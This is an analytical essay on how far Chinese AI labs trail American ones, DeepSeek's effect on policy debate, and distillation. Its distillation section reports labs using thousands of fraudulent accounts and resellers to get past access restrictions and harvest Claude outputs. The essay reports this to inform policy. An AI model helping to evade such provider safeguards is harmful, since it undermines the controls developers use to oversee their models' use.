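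Critics can therefore object that CAISI's conclusion relies on tests nobody else can check. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and it published the result before describing the test in detail, which it promised to do later. The ARC-AGI-2 questions it used are not public either. CAISI also chose the hacking challenges, from an existing training platform, and estimated part of V4's score on them statistically. It also has a stake in the result, because one of its stated jobs is to advance American leadership. When it published its 2025 evaluation, Howard Lutnick, the secretary of its parent department, announced that "American AI dominates".

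But there are good reasons to keep tests private. Developers can train towards public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and the questions leak into training data. Epoch AI, which has no such mandate, also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and thinks their developers may tune them more for public ones. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA, so it was probably running the model properly. The ARC-AGI-2 questions belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, which could contradict CAISI if the score were wrong. Eight months is therefore more credible than DeepSeek's two, but accepting the exact number requires trusting CAISI.

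The pattern was similar for GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Z.ai rated the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both from the spring of 2026. CAISI found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 by mid-July, so it trailed GPT-5.2 by seven months at most.

### How one model can be weeks behind and months behind

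After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, people again claimed that China had caught up. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. scaling01 observed that 24 of the 35 tested vision or multi-step tool use, and that none tested hacking, biology, chemistry or very long texts.

The testing company Artificial Analysis gives such tool use and short coding problems 58% of the weight in its commercial index. scaling01 found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index, while K3's gap on the ECI was 4.4 to 5.3 months. K3 was close to the best American models at writing code and making web pages, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

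Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a benchmark in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. The American models took full control of the target, the most serious level, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so on none.

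K3 did better in a simulated 20-hour attack on a company network, with the duration based on how long a human expert would need. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished all of them in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards that would have stopped the public from using the American models this way, so the comparison is of the models' capabilities.

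The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran these tests with CAISI, had earlier found that on cyber tasks the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, according to NDTV. AISI put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. This narrowing is the best evidence of catching up in a dangerous field, but it covers only one kind of skill. K3's later results show that a model can be a few months behind on average and still fail completely at the hardest part of the work.

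Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used another method in September 2026 and estimated the gap at 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a human. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla fitted one curve to closed models and another to open ones. Task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones.

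If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. The ECI shows no sign of this, and I would not rely much on two fitted growth rates. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

Stanford University's figure of 2.7% is the least useful. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), it compares two March 2026 scores on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview scored 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score.

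The 2.7% figure means very little. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful, and adding 1,000 points to every model's score would change the percentage without changing any votes. A lead of 39 points implies that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small lead in which chat answers people prefer, and it doesn't indicate how many months ByteDance would need to close it. The Next Web contrasts the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but the earlier figures were differences on ordinary benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show a trend.

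### Models the public hasn't seen

All these estimates date a model from its release, which understates the American lead. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, and even then it did not go on general release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would raise Epoch's average from seven months to nine. The two months are a personal estimate, but some upward correction is surely right.

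The release date is often the wrong one to use when estimating what would happen if an American lab stopped building. A dangerous capability exists once a lab has it, whether or not customers can buy it, so the estimate should include the months when only the lab had the model.

### Has China been catching up?

Chinese labs greatly narrowed the gap with the American frontier between May 2024 and early 2025. Since then the gap has mostly held steady, narrowing after a major Chinese release and widening after the next American one. In late 2026 Chinese labs seem to have begun to fall further behind, though the evidence covers only a few months.

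| Date of the data | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and frontier models, ECI | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| March 2026 | Stanford, in The Next Web | Users' votes | 39 points ("2.7%") |
| April 2026 | CAISI, in NIST | V4 Pro, public and private tests | 8 months |
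| Mid-2026 | UK AISI, in NDTV | Open-weight models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task | 4.4 months |

The numbers shrink slightly towards the bottom of the table, but much of that comes from the change of method. CAISI's overall trend lines show an American lead of roughly eight months. In its cyber results since early 2025, Chinese and American models both improve, but the Chinese models stay behind.

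The rates of improvement also suggest that the gap is holding steady. scaling01 estimated in July 2026 that Z.ai was gaining 16.2 ECI points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic. If those trends continued, the Chinese labs would never catch up. On the Artificial Analysis index they would pass the American labs in late 2027, but that index favours the skills at which the Chinese labs are strongest.

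In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the American frontier, with six as his best guess, and noted that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. He thought the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". When models improve faster, each month of delay means a larger difference in capability, so Chinese models can fall further behind in capability even if they trail by fewer months.

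By November the press was reporting that Chinese models were losing ground. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that they could be up to nine months behind. He reported an 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index, where the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese model 47. In July the gap had been three points, with Fable 5 at 60 and Kimi K3 at 57.

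The comparison exaggerates the change. Artificial Analysis replaced its set of tests in September, and K3 then scored 44, nine points behind the new leader, Claude Fable 5.1, at 53. Part of the widening therefore came from the new tests and part from a new American model. But if the index stayed the same after that, the American lead doubled from nine points to eighteen in about two months, because the best American score rose by twelve points and the best Chinese score by three.

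Two later publications give smaller figures. In December, ChinaTalk estimated a lag of six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half. But ChinaTalk relies mainly on Epoch's long-run average, so its figure is weak evidence about what happened that autumn.

The Chinese release schedule is a better guide to the next few months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Business Times, reports possible delays at two companies, citing unnamed people familiar with them. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month, but the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025, but one source estimated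 that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027 if the company loses its access to overseas computing power. If both models are late and no other Chinese lab releases a new flagship in the meantime, the best Chinese model will get older while American labs replace theirs, and the measured gap will grow by almost a month every month until the next Chinese flagship arrives.

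## How did DeepSeek change the arguments for continuing to build?

At the end of 2024, most people who followed AI thought that only American companies were at the frontier. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) list these companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and recall that no Chinese company seemed able to match their models. In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan of the Washington think tank CSIS attributes this confidence partly to American firms' huge computing budgets, an advantage the Biden administration tried to protect with export controls.

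Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a congressional committee in written answers that the company judged R1 to have "temporarily narrowed" the American lead from 18 months to 6 (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). The 18-month figure was probably too high, because Epoch AI's index never shows a gap of more than 14 months. But people believed at the time that China was a long way behind, and they based their arguments on that belief.

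If that was right, the "someone else" who would replace an American lab was another American lab. Slowing all of them at once also looked feasible, at least legally, because one legislature could bind every company that mattered. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said the Western companies "can all be brought under the same law". He saw no equivalent for the United States and China, whose governments have no common authority above them.

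Amodei said that opponents of American AI bills had already spent a year or so warning that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. DeepSeek gave them a Chinese lab that looked capable of it. Anthropic had been watching DeepSeek for over a year as the likely leader in China, and Amodei thought the public was overreacting. He said that three to five American companies had been able to make frontier or near-frontier models, and now it was the same three to five "and one company in China". That one addition mattered to the argument because the company was beyond the reach of American law.

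### The reaction in January 2025

On 27 January, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore, this was the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock market history and more than twice the previous record of about $279 billion, also Nvidia's. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, put the total fall in American stocks at over $1 trillion.

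President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries" the same day. But he also welcomed the prospect of spending less money, and when a reporter asked whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he answered "No" and called it "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project (2025).

Investors and politicians drew nearly opposite lessons from the same model. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Meyer that shares had fallen because people thought a fast follower could capture many of the gains. In that case, he said, the much larger investment needed to be at the frontier "just isn't worth it", though he added that nobody knew whether this was true. An American company that accepted this argument would spend less, but the expected response in Washington was to spend more. Ben Ansell, an Oxford political scientist,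 predicted that investment would keep growing and that technology billionaires would persuade Trump that the contest was existential.

Taking DeepSeek as a reason to race is puzzling, because coming first gains very little if a follower can catch up cheaply within months. Coming first could bring lasting dominance only if followers could no longer catch up after some point. AI development would have to work differently from that point on, and R1 was not evidence that it would.

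*DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), a collection of views from the Council on Foreign Relations, reported that many commentators compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 made Americans fear that they had fallen behind. Atalan rejected the comparison because the Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American expertise or resources, whereas DeepSeek relied on American chips and drew on American research. This difference matters for predicting what would happen if an American lab stopped building. The Soviet Union could probably have launched Sputnik without an American space programme, but it is much less obvious that DeepSeek would have built R1 in January 2025 if OpenAI had never built o1.

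### The argument that China sets the baseline

Few people set out the whole argument. Assembled from what they did say, it runs like this:

1. A Chinese lab can build models close to the American frontier.
2. It will keep going whatever American labs do, and American laws don't bind it.
3. The American lead is short enough for a slowdown to lose it.
4. The world would be worse off if China reached the most powerful systems first.
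5. Therefore slowing down in America would not prevent those systems and would make the outcome worse, so American labs should keep building.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the argument to oppose regulation. In a post about R1, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, he wrote that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung" American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same. He added, "Obviously not", but Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, so the decision was almost certainly not a response to the release.

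Sacks's estimate of America's lead over China has grown since January 2025, when he put it at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. A year later, Fortune (2026) reported his worry that America could lose the race if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws. Later in 2026, after leaving the White House, he estimated the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was arguing against an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them.

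A longer lead should leave more room for regulation, but Sacks's conclusion stayed the same. To complete his argument, he would have to estimate how much delay a particular rule would cause. For example, a safety test that delayed each release by a month would not by itself eliminate a six-month lead.

OpenAI made a similar case in March 2025, when the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing", though he considered R1 itself "at best on par with several US models".

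Lehane then applied the argument to state AI laws and copyright. State legislatures had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and he argued that they would burden American companies and be hard to enforce against Chinese ones. He asked for a voluntary federal arrangement that would shield companies from state rules on frontier models. He also argued that Chinese developers probably had access to all the same data and were unlikely to respect other countries' restrictions, so copyright limits on training would hold back only American labs. Google also asked for weaker copyright restrictions, according to GZERO Media's *Inside the fight to shape Trump’s AI policy*.

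Granting either request would have saved OpenAI money or legal trouble even if China had no AI industry. That is a reason to ask for evidence that these particular laws would make America lose its lead, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The restraints were also much milder than stopping, so even if everything Lehane wrote about copyright is true, it doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI closed.

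Anthropic used R1 to argue for more government oversight. In its own submission that month, Anthropic (2025) reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about turning biological agents into weapons, even when the wording was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be dangerous in this way, but a later model might be. It therefore wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, and thought testing should become compulsory if evidence of critical risks emerged.

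Clark later reported that R1-0528, the May 2025 update, refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions that specialists had rated as concerning, while two of Anthropic's Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. This supports the claim that a Chinese replacement would be less careful, though Anthropic's models refused only about half of the questions.

### Amodei's case for chip controls

Amodei thought claims that DeepSeek threatened American leadership were greatly overstated, partly because he calculated that V3's cost was roughly on trend. But he also wrote that the company's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

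When a developer finds a way to train a model for half the money, it usually keeps its budget and trains a better model, so DeepSeek's savings would not reduce the demand for chips. Amodei expected American and Chinese labs to adopt DeepSeek's cost-saving methods and go on to spend billions on each model. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips, but thought China would have them only if it could buy or smuggle them, because its own chips would not be competitive in time.

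Amodei saw two possible worlds. In the "bipolar" one, China gets millions of chips, and both it and the United States have the strongest models. He thought China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and already had a larger industrial base. In the "unipolar" one, China doesn't get the chips, and for a time only the United States and its allies have such models. They might make that lead last, since AI can help to build better AI. He argued that only well-enforced export controls could prevent China from getting the chips.

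He did not think DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips proved that the controls had failed. The controls were not designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He reasoned that a smuggler can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei called the warning that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". A country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back, but accelerating leaves less time to be careful. Amodei wants chip controls to provide a buffer. He suggested that with a two-year lead, which he considered the largest feasible, America could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, America would have to fear both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination, and it would have no time for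 its own precautions.

This argument is better than the one Sacks used, because it recognizes that policy can change the length of the lead and includes a plan for the extra time. But several companies would still be racing one another in Amodei's unipolar world, so the lead over China would be useful only if all the American labs slowed down together. Chip controls could remove the main objection to a law requiring them to slow down, but legislators would still need to pass one.

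The controls would also weaken one of Anthropic's competitors, though Amodei wrote that he didn't see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries and that his concern was the authoritarian government they answer to.

### Is a close race a reason to stop racing?

Goldstein and Salib disputed every step of the case for racing in Lawfare, a legal and security publication. They doubted that China had caught up, because OpenAI had already announced o3, which was far ahead of R1. But their main argument assumed that China had caught up. They asked readers to imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at the beginning, might reasonably run. If both runners are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should cancel it.

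One inequality captures the reasoning. Let p be a country's chance of winning, W the value of winning and L the cost of losing, and let a cancelled race be worth nothing to either side. Racing is better than cancelling only if

p × W > (1 − p) × L

If losing is four times as bad as winning is good, a country should race only when its chance of winning is above 80%. At even odds, it should race only if the prize is larger than the loss. DeepSeek's success is evidence that China is closer, which lowers America's estimated chance of winning, so on these assumptions it weakens the case for racing.

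They anticipate the objection that a longer lead in AI may be worth disproportionately more, because better AI speeds up the growth that pays for still better AI. They reply that this gives the leader a reason to press on, but that when two countries are nearly tied, extra effort gains little and the opponent can match it. This reply is less convincing than the footrace. If small leads grow into large ones, much of a small lead's value comes from what it makes possible later, and a country level with its rival may be desperate to get one.

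The inequality also assumes that cancelling is possible. If the only choices are winning and losing, Goldstein and Salib agree that one should "run like mad". They propose a joint American and Chinese lab, with shared profits and governance, that would stay at the frontier and give both countries the strongest systems at the same time. Each country would need to check that the other was not racing in secret. They think this would be easier because the largest computing clusters are hard to hide. They also cite the New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces until the arrangement broke down because of Russia's war in Ukraine.

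Amodei was sceptical about this sort of cooperation, though he thought America should try it. He had heard that American officials who raised AI safety with China had met little interest, and he guessed that a treaty might make things 10% safer. He thought only compelling evidence of danger to every country would persuade two rival powers to pause.

Amodei, Goldstein and Salib all think a large lead is worth having, and Amodei wants export controls in order to move America further ahead. Goldstein and Salib disagree with him about whether America can get there safely. They warn that a country might start a war merely because it expected its rival to gain such a lead. Amodei's unipolar world would have to come about without provoking such a war.

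### Does more compute still win?

Other critics accepted that DeepSeek was impressive but doubted that it could lead the field. Itamar Friedman, who runs a code-generation start-up and used to direct machine vision research at Alibaba, told Meyer that efficiency gains would eventually reach a limit, after which doing more work would require scale. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University estimated that export controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%. He expected them to take another year or two to have a serious effect, as American companies installed newer chips that China couldn't buy. If he was right, R1 came too early to be a good test of the controls.

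Rush Doshi, in Froman's collection, divided the commentators into "downplayers" and "hypers". The downplayers suspected that DeepSeek had more advanced chips than it could admit to, and thought future systems would need even more computing power. The hypers thought DeepSeek had got around export controls, by innovating or by obtaining the chips anyway, and that no company could protect its lead for long. Michael Horowitz, another contributor, took a position between them. He thought DeepSeek's ability to build on existing models showed that the advantage of going first might be limited, and that export controls generally just buy time.

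Chinese engineers reacted sharply to Amodei's essay. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collects comments from Chinese chat groups, including "Blowing out someone else’s candle won’t make yours shine any brighter". It also translates a long rebuttal by an unnamed engineer, who agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek was no miracle. He argued that any team with enough capital and engineering skill could have reached the same level in 2024 or 2025 by following a well-established path. He compared AI to energy or cloud computing, industries that no country can monopolise, and concluded that export controls could delay some breakthroughs and change the pace of competition but not stop the spread of AI.

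This reply concedes a great deal to Amodei, because he wanted at most two years and a change of tempo could provide them. If any competent team can follow an established path, as the engineer's account of DeepSeek's success suggests, then a follower is easy to replace. But the engineer didn't say who would have established the path without the American labs.

### What the labs wrote into their safety policies

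Since R1 came out, two leading American labs have changed their safety rules to take account of competitors. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer" releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set four conditions for doing this. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

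The clause does not name China or any company, so it would apply equally to a release by Meta or xAI. It concerns safeguards, not whether OpenAI should keep building. The reasoning is presumably that OpenAI's precautions prevent less harm once a criminal can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. R1 probably would not have met the condition, though a stronger open-weight model with equally weak safeguards might. Anthropic found that R1 refused very little but was not capable enough to create materially new national security risks.

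Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. If several labs adopted the same rule, each could keep lowering its safeguards in response to the others. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits how far it would lower its own, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met its conditions.

Anthropic's change went further because it affected whether the company would keep building. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing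 ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". That heading doesn't single out China, and neither does the executive's explanation or Anthropic's published argument for the change. Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

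OpenAI and Anthropic wrote at length about China in their letters to the White House, but when they explained what they would do if a competitor was less careful, they referred to competitors of any nationality. This is what we would expect if the nearest replacement for an American lab is still another American lab. Both changes came after R1, so DeepSeek may have influenced them, but neither company needed a Chinese rival to justify them.

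### The facts in dispute

People disagree less about the size of the American lead than their rhetoric suggests. Sacks's estimates range from three to nine months, Anthropic put the lead after R1 at six, and Epoch AI's average is seven. People who accept similar estimates still recommend different policies, such as deregulation, chip controls or a treaty.

They disagree much more about whether the lead can grow. Amodei's plan fails if China can get millions of advanced chips, or if it can match the frontier without them. It also depends on a lead lasting once AI speeds up its own development. If followers can always catch up a few months later, as Horowitz's comment about limited first-mover advantages might suggest, a country that slows down gives up much less than Sacks or Amodei feared.

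How Beijing would respond to an American slowdown is harder to know. Sacks was sure that China would not restrain itself, Amodei thought it unlikely without compelling evidence of danger, and Goldstein and Salib thought that shared fear of losing could make a deal possible. DeepSeek's models provide almost no evidence on this question, because they show what a Chinese company could do while America was building as fast as it could.

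How much DeepSeek relied on American models is also disputed. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and the Chinese engineer replied that DeepSeek could have reached R1-Zero's level without any of OpenAI's data.

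## How much do Chinese labs owe to distilling American models?

Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, and by 2026 some were doing so on an enormous scale. How much this helps them is far less certain, and nobody has shown publicly that DeepSeek needed it to build V3 or R1. The best-known estimate is that distillation halves the Chinese labs' lag, from about 13 months to six and a half. But that estimate depends heavily on how much more compute American labs have and how many months of lead the extra compute gives them.

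### How one model learns from another

In distillation, the model that supplies the outputs is the teacher and the model that trains on them is the student. The developer puts many questions to the teacher, usually throws out the bad answers, and trains the student to predict the rest one token at a time. The training tries to reduce this number:

loss = −(sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the student gave to the teacher's tokens)

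A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student assigned it a 90% probability, and 4.6 if the student assigned it 1%. Training therefore changes the student most where its output would have differed from the teacher's.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do the same, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Disputes begin when a competitor distills a model without permission. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all consider this a breach of their terms of service. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, described it to the Senate Judiciary Committee as a contractual violation.

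Reasoning steps are the most useful outputs to copy. The model being trained learns almost nothing from the answer to a maths problem alone. A full solution may run to thousands of tokens and show which method to try, how to check it and what to do when it fails. The Jamestown Foundation, which studies Chinese research papers on the subject, calls step-by-step reasoning the most expensive capability to build and the one in which American labs lead most clearly.

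A lab without a better model to copy has to use reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computing power. With 16 attempts at each question, as in R1-Zero's training, a model that solves a problem only once in a thousand tries will fail all 16 about 98% of the time and learn nothing from it. If a better model provides a worked solution, the weaker one can learn from that problem straight away. According to an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times in October 2026, American firms now spend more than half their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A lab that copies the results can avoid part of that computing.

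A lab that distills still has to do some reinforcement learning of its own. A student model trained only on good solutions gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and one early slip in a long task can put it in a situation that none of the examples covered. Reinforcement learning provides that practice. Epoch AI cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, as saying that reasoning well across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower therefore still needs to build practice tasks with automatic checks, and it needs the chips to run them.

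Chips matter for the copying too. How good the student becomes depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much compute it has for training, as Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the forum.)

### What happened when DeepSeek distilled R1

DeepSeek ran the best-known public experiment on its own model. It used R1 to help prepare about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them, including four based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, without giving these students any reinforcement learning of their own. Epoch AI lists the scores by size:

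| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The Economist article gives a before-and-after comparison for one small student, whose score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

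How much of R1's ability a student keeps depends on the test. The smallest student kept most of it on MATH, the easier mathematics test, but scored nearly two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME. On GPQA, which has four options per question, it scored 33.8%, only 8.8 points better than guessing. The largest student did much better, but it is not as small relative to R1 as its name suggests, because it uses almost as many parameters for each token. R1 does have far more room to store knowledge, with 671 billion parameters in total, 21 times as many as the student.

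Guo and colleagues, who developed R1, also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the version distilled from R1. Distillation therefore improved the small model far more than reinforcement learning did. But the developers first had to train R1 with reinforcement learning, and none of the models distilled from it performed as well as R1.

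The experiment probably makes distillation look more useful than it would be for a Chinese lab copying Claude or GPT. DeepSeek owned the teacher and could read all of its reasoning, while American companies try to hide their models' reasoning. The students also started out very weak, and a lab whose own model is only months behind the teacher has less to gain.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI to make V3 and R1?

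OpenAI told the Financial Times in late January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. OpenAI did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell how much data DeepSeek had taken or whether it had used any for V3 or R1.

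DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, in the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*. The researchers wrote that V3's pre-training data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, and that they had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models. They admitted that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3 might have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly.

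DeepSeek's researchers also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said in an article carried by Scientific American that he could not be completely sure of this. But he said that other labs had since tried DeepSeek's recipe, and their results suggested that it worked well enough without OpenAI's data.

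DeepSeek's denial is credible for R1's reasoning. R1-Zero's training needed no worked solutions, and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. But DeepSeek has not released its training data, so nobody outside the company can verify the denial.

V3 probably learned something from OpenAI's models, but the public evidence doesn't show how or how much. The Economist reports that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, as we would expect if they had trained on those models' answers. The developers could have collected the answers deliberately, or the answers could have been in training data taken from the web, which DeepSeek says may have happened with V3.

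DeepSeek's biggest debt to OpenAI may be for showing that language models were worth building, rather than for data. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis, and ChatGPT persuaded its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet. This is one person's account of what might have happened, but a follower can save years by learning from a leader what to build, even if it never distills the leader's models.

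### The accusations of 2026

The evidence about Chinese labs as a group is much stronger, and almost all of it is from 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to a House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' capabilities, according to TechInformed. Just Security reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its access restrictions and systematically collect outputs.

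Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through intermediaries that resell it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

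Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much larger numbers. It counted almost 190 million exchanges by five companies:

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
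| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February report. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have produced 100 billion tokens. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 would have produced a little over a billion, and Epoch estimates that distilling R1 into another model takes around 4 billion tokens. So DeepSeek could have used Claude to improve particular skills, but 150,000 exchanges are unlikely to explain the overall quality of its models. Anthropic did not say when the exchanges took place, so they don't show whether distillation contributed to V3 and R1. They also don't show how much DeepSeek took from other companies, because Anthropic sees only its own traffic.

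By July 2026, the volume attributed to DeepSeek was 80 times the February figure of 150,000 exchanges, and the daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. The February figure is therefore too old to support the claim that DeepSeek hardly distils American models. However, a campaign in the summer of 2026 proves nothing about models released 18 months earlier.

The number of exchanges is also an imperfect measure of how much training data the labs collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't say it saved them all. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. But the totals leave out transcripts that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought from data vendors, and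 whatever MiniMax gathered from a reselling service that Anthropic says it ran through a shell company.

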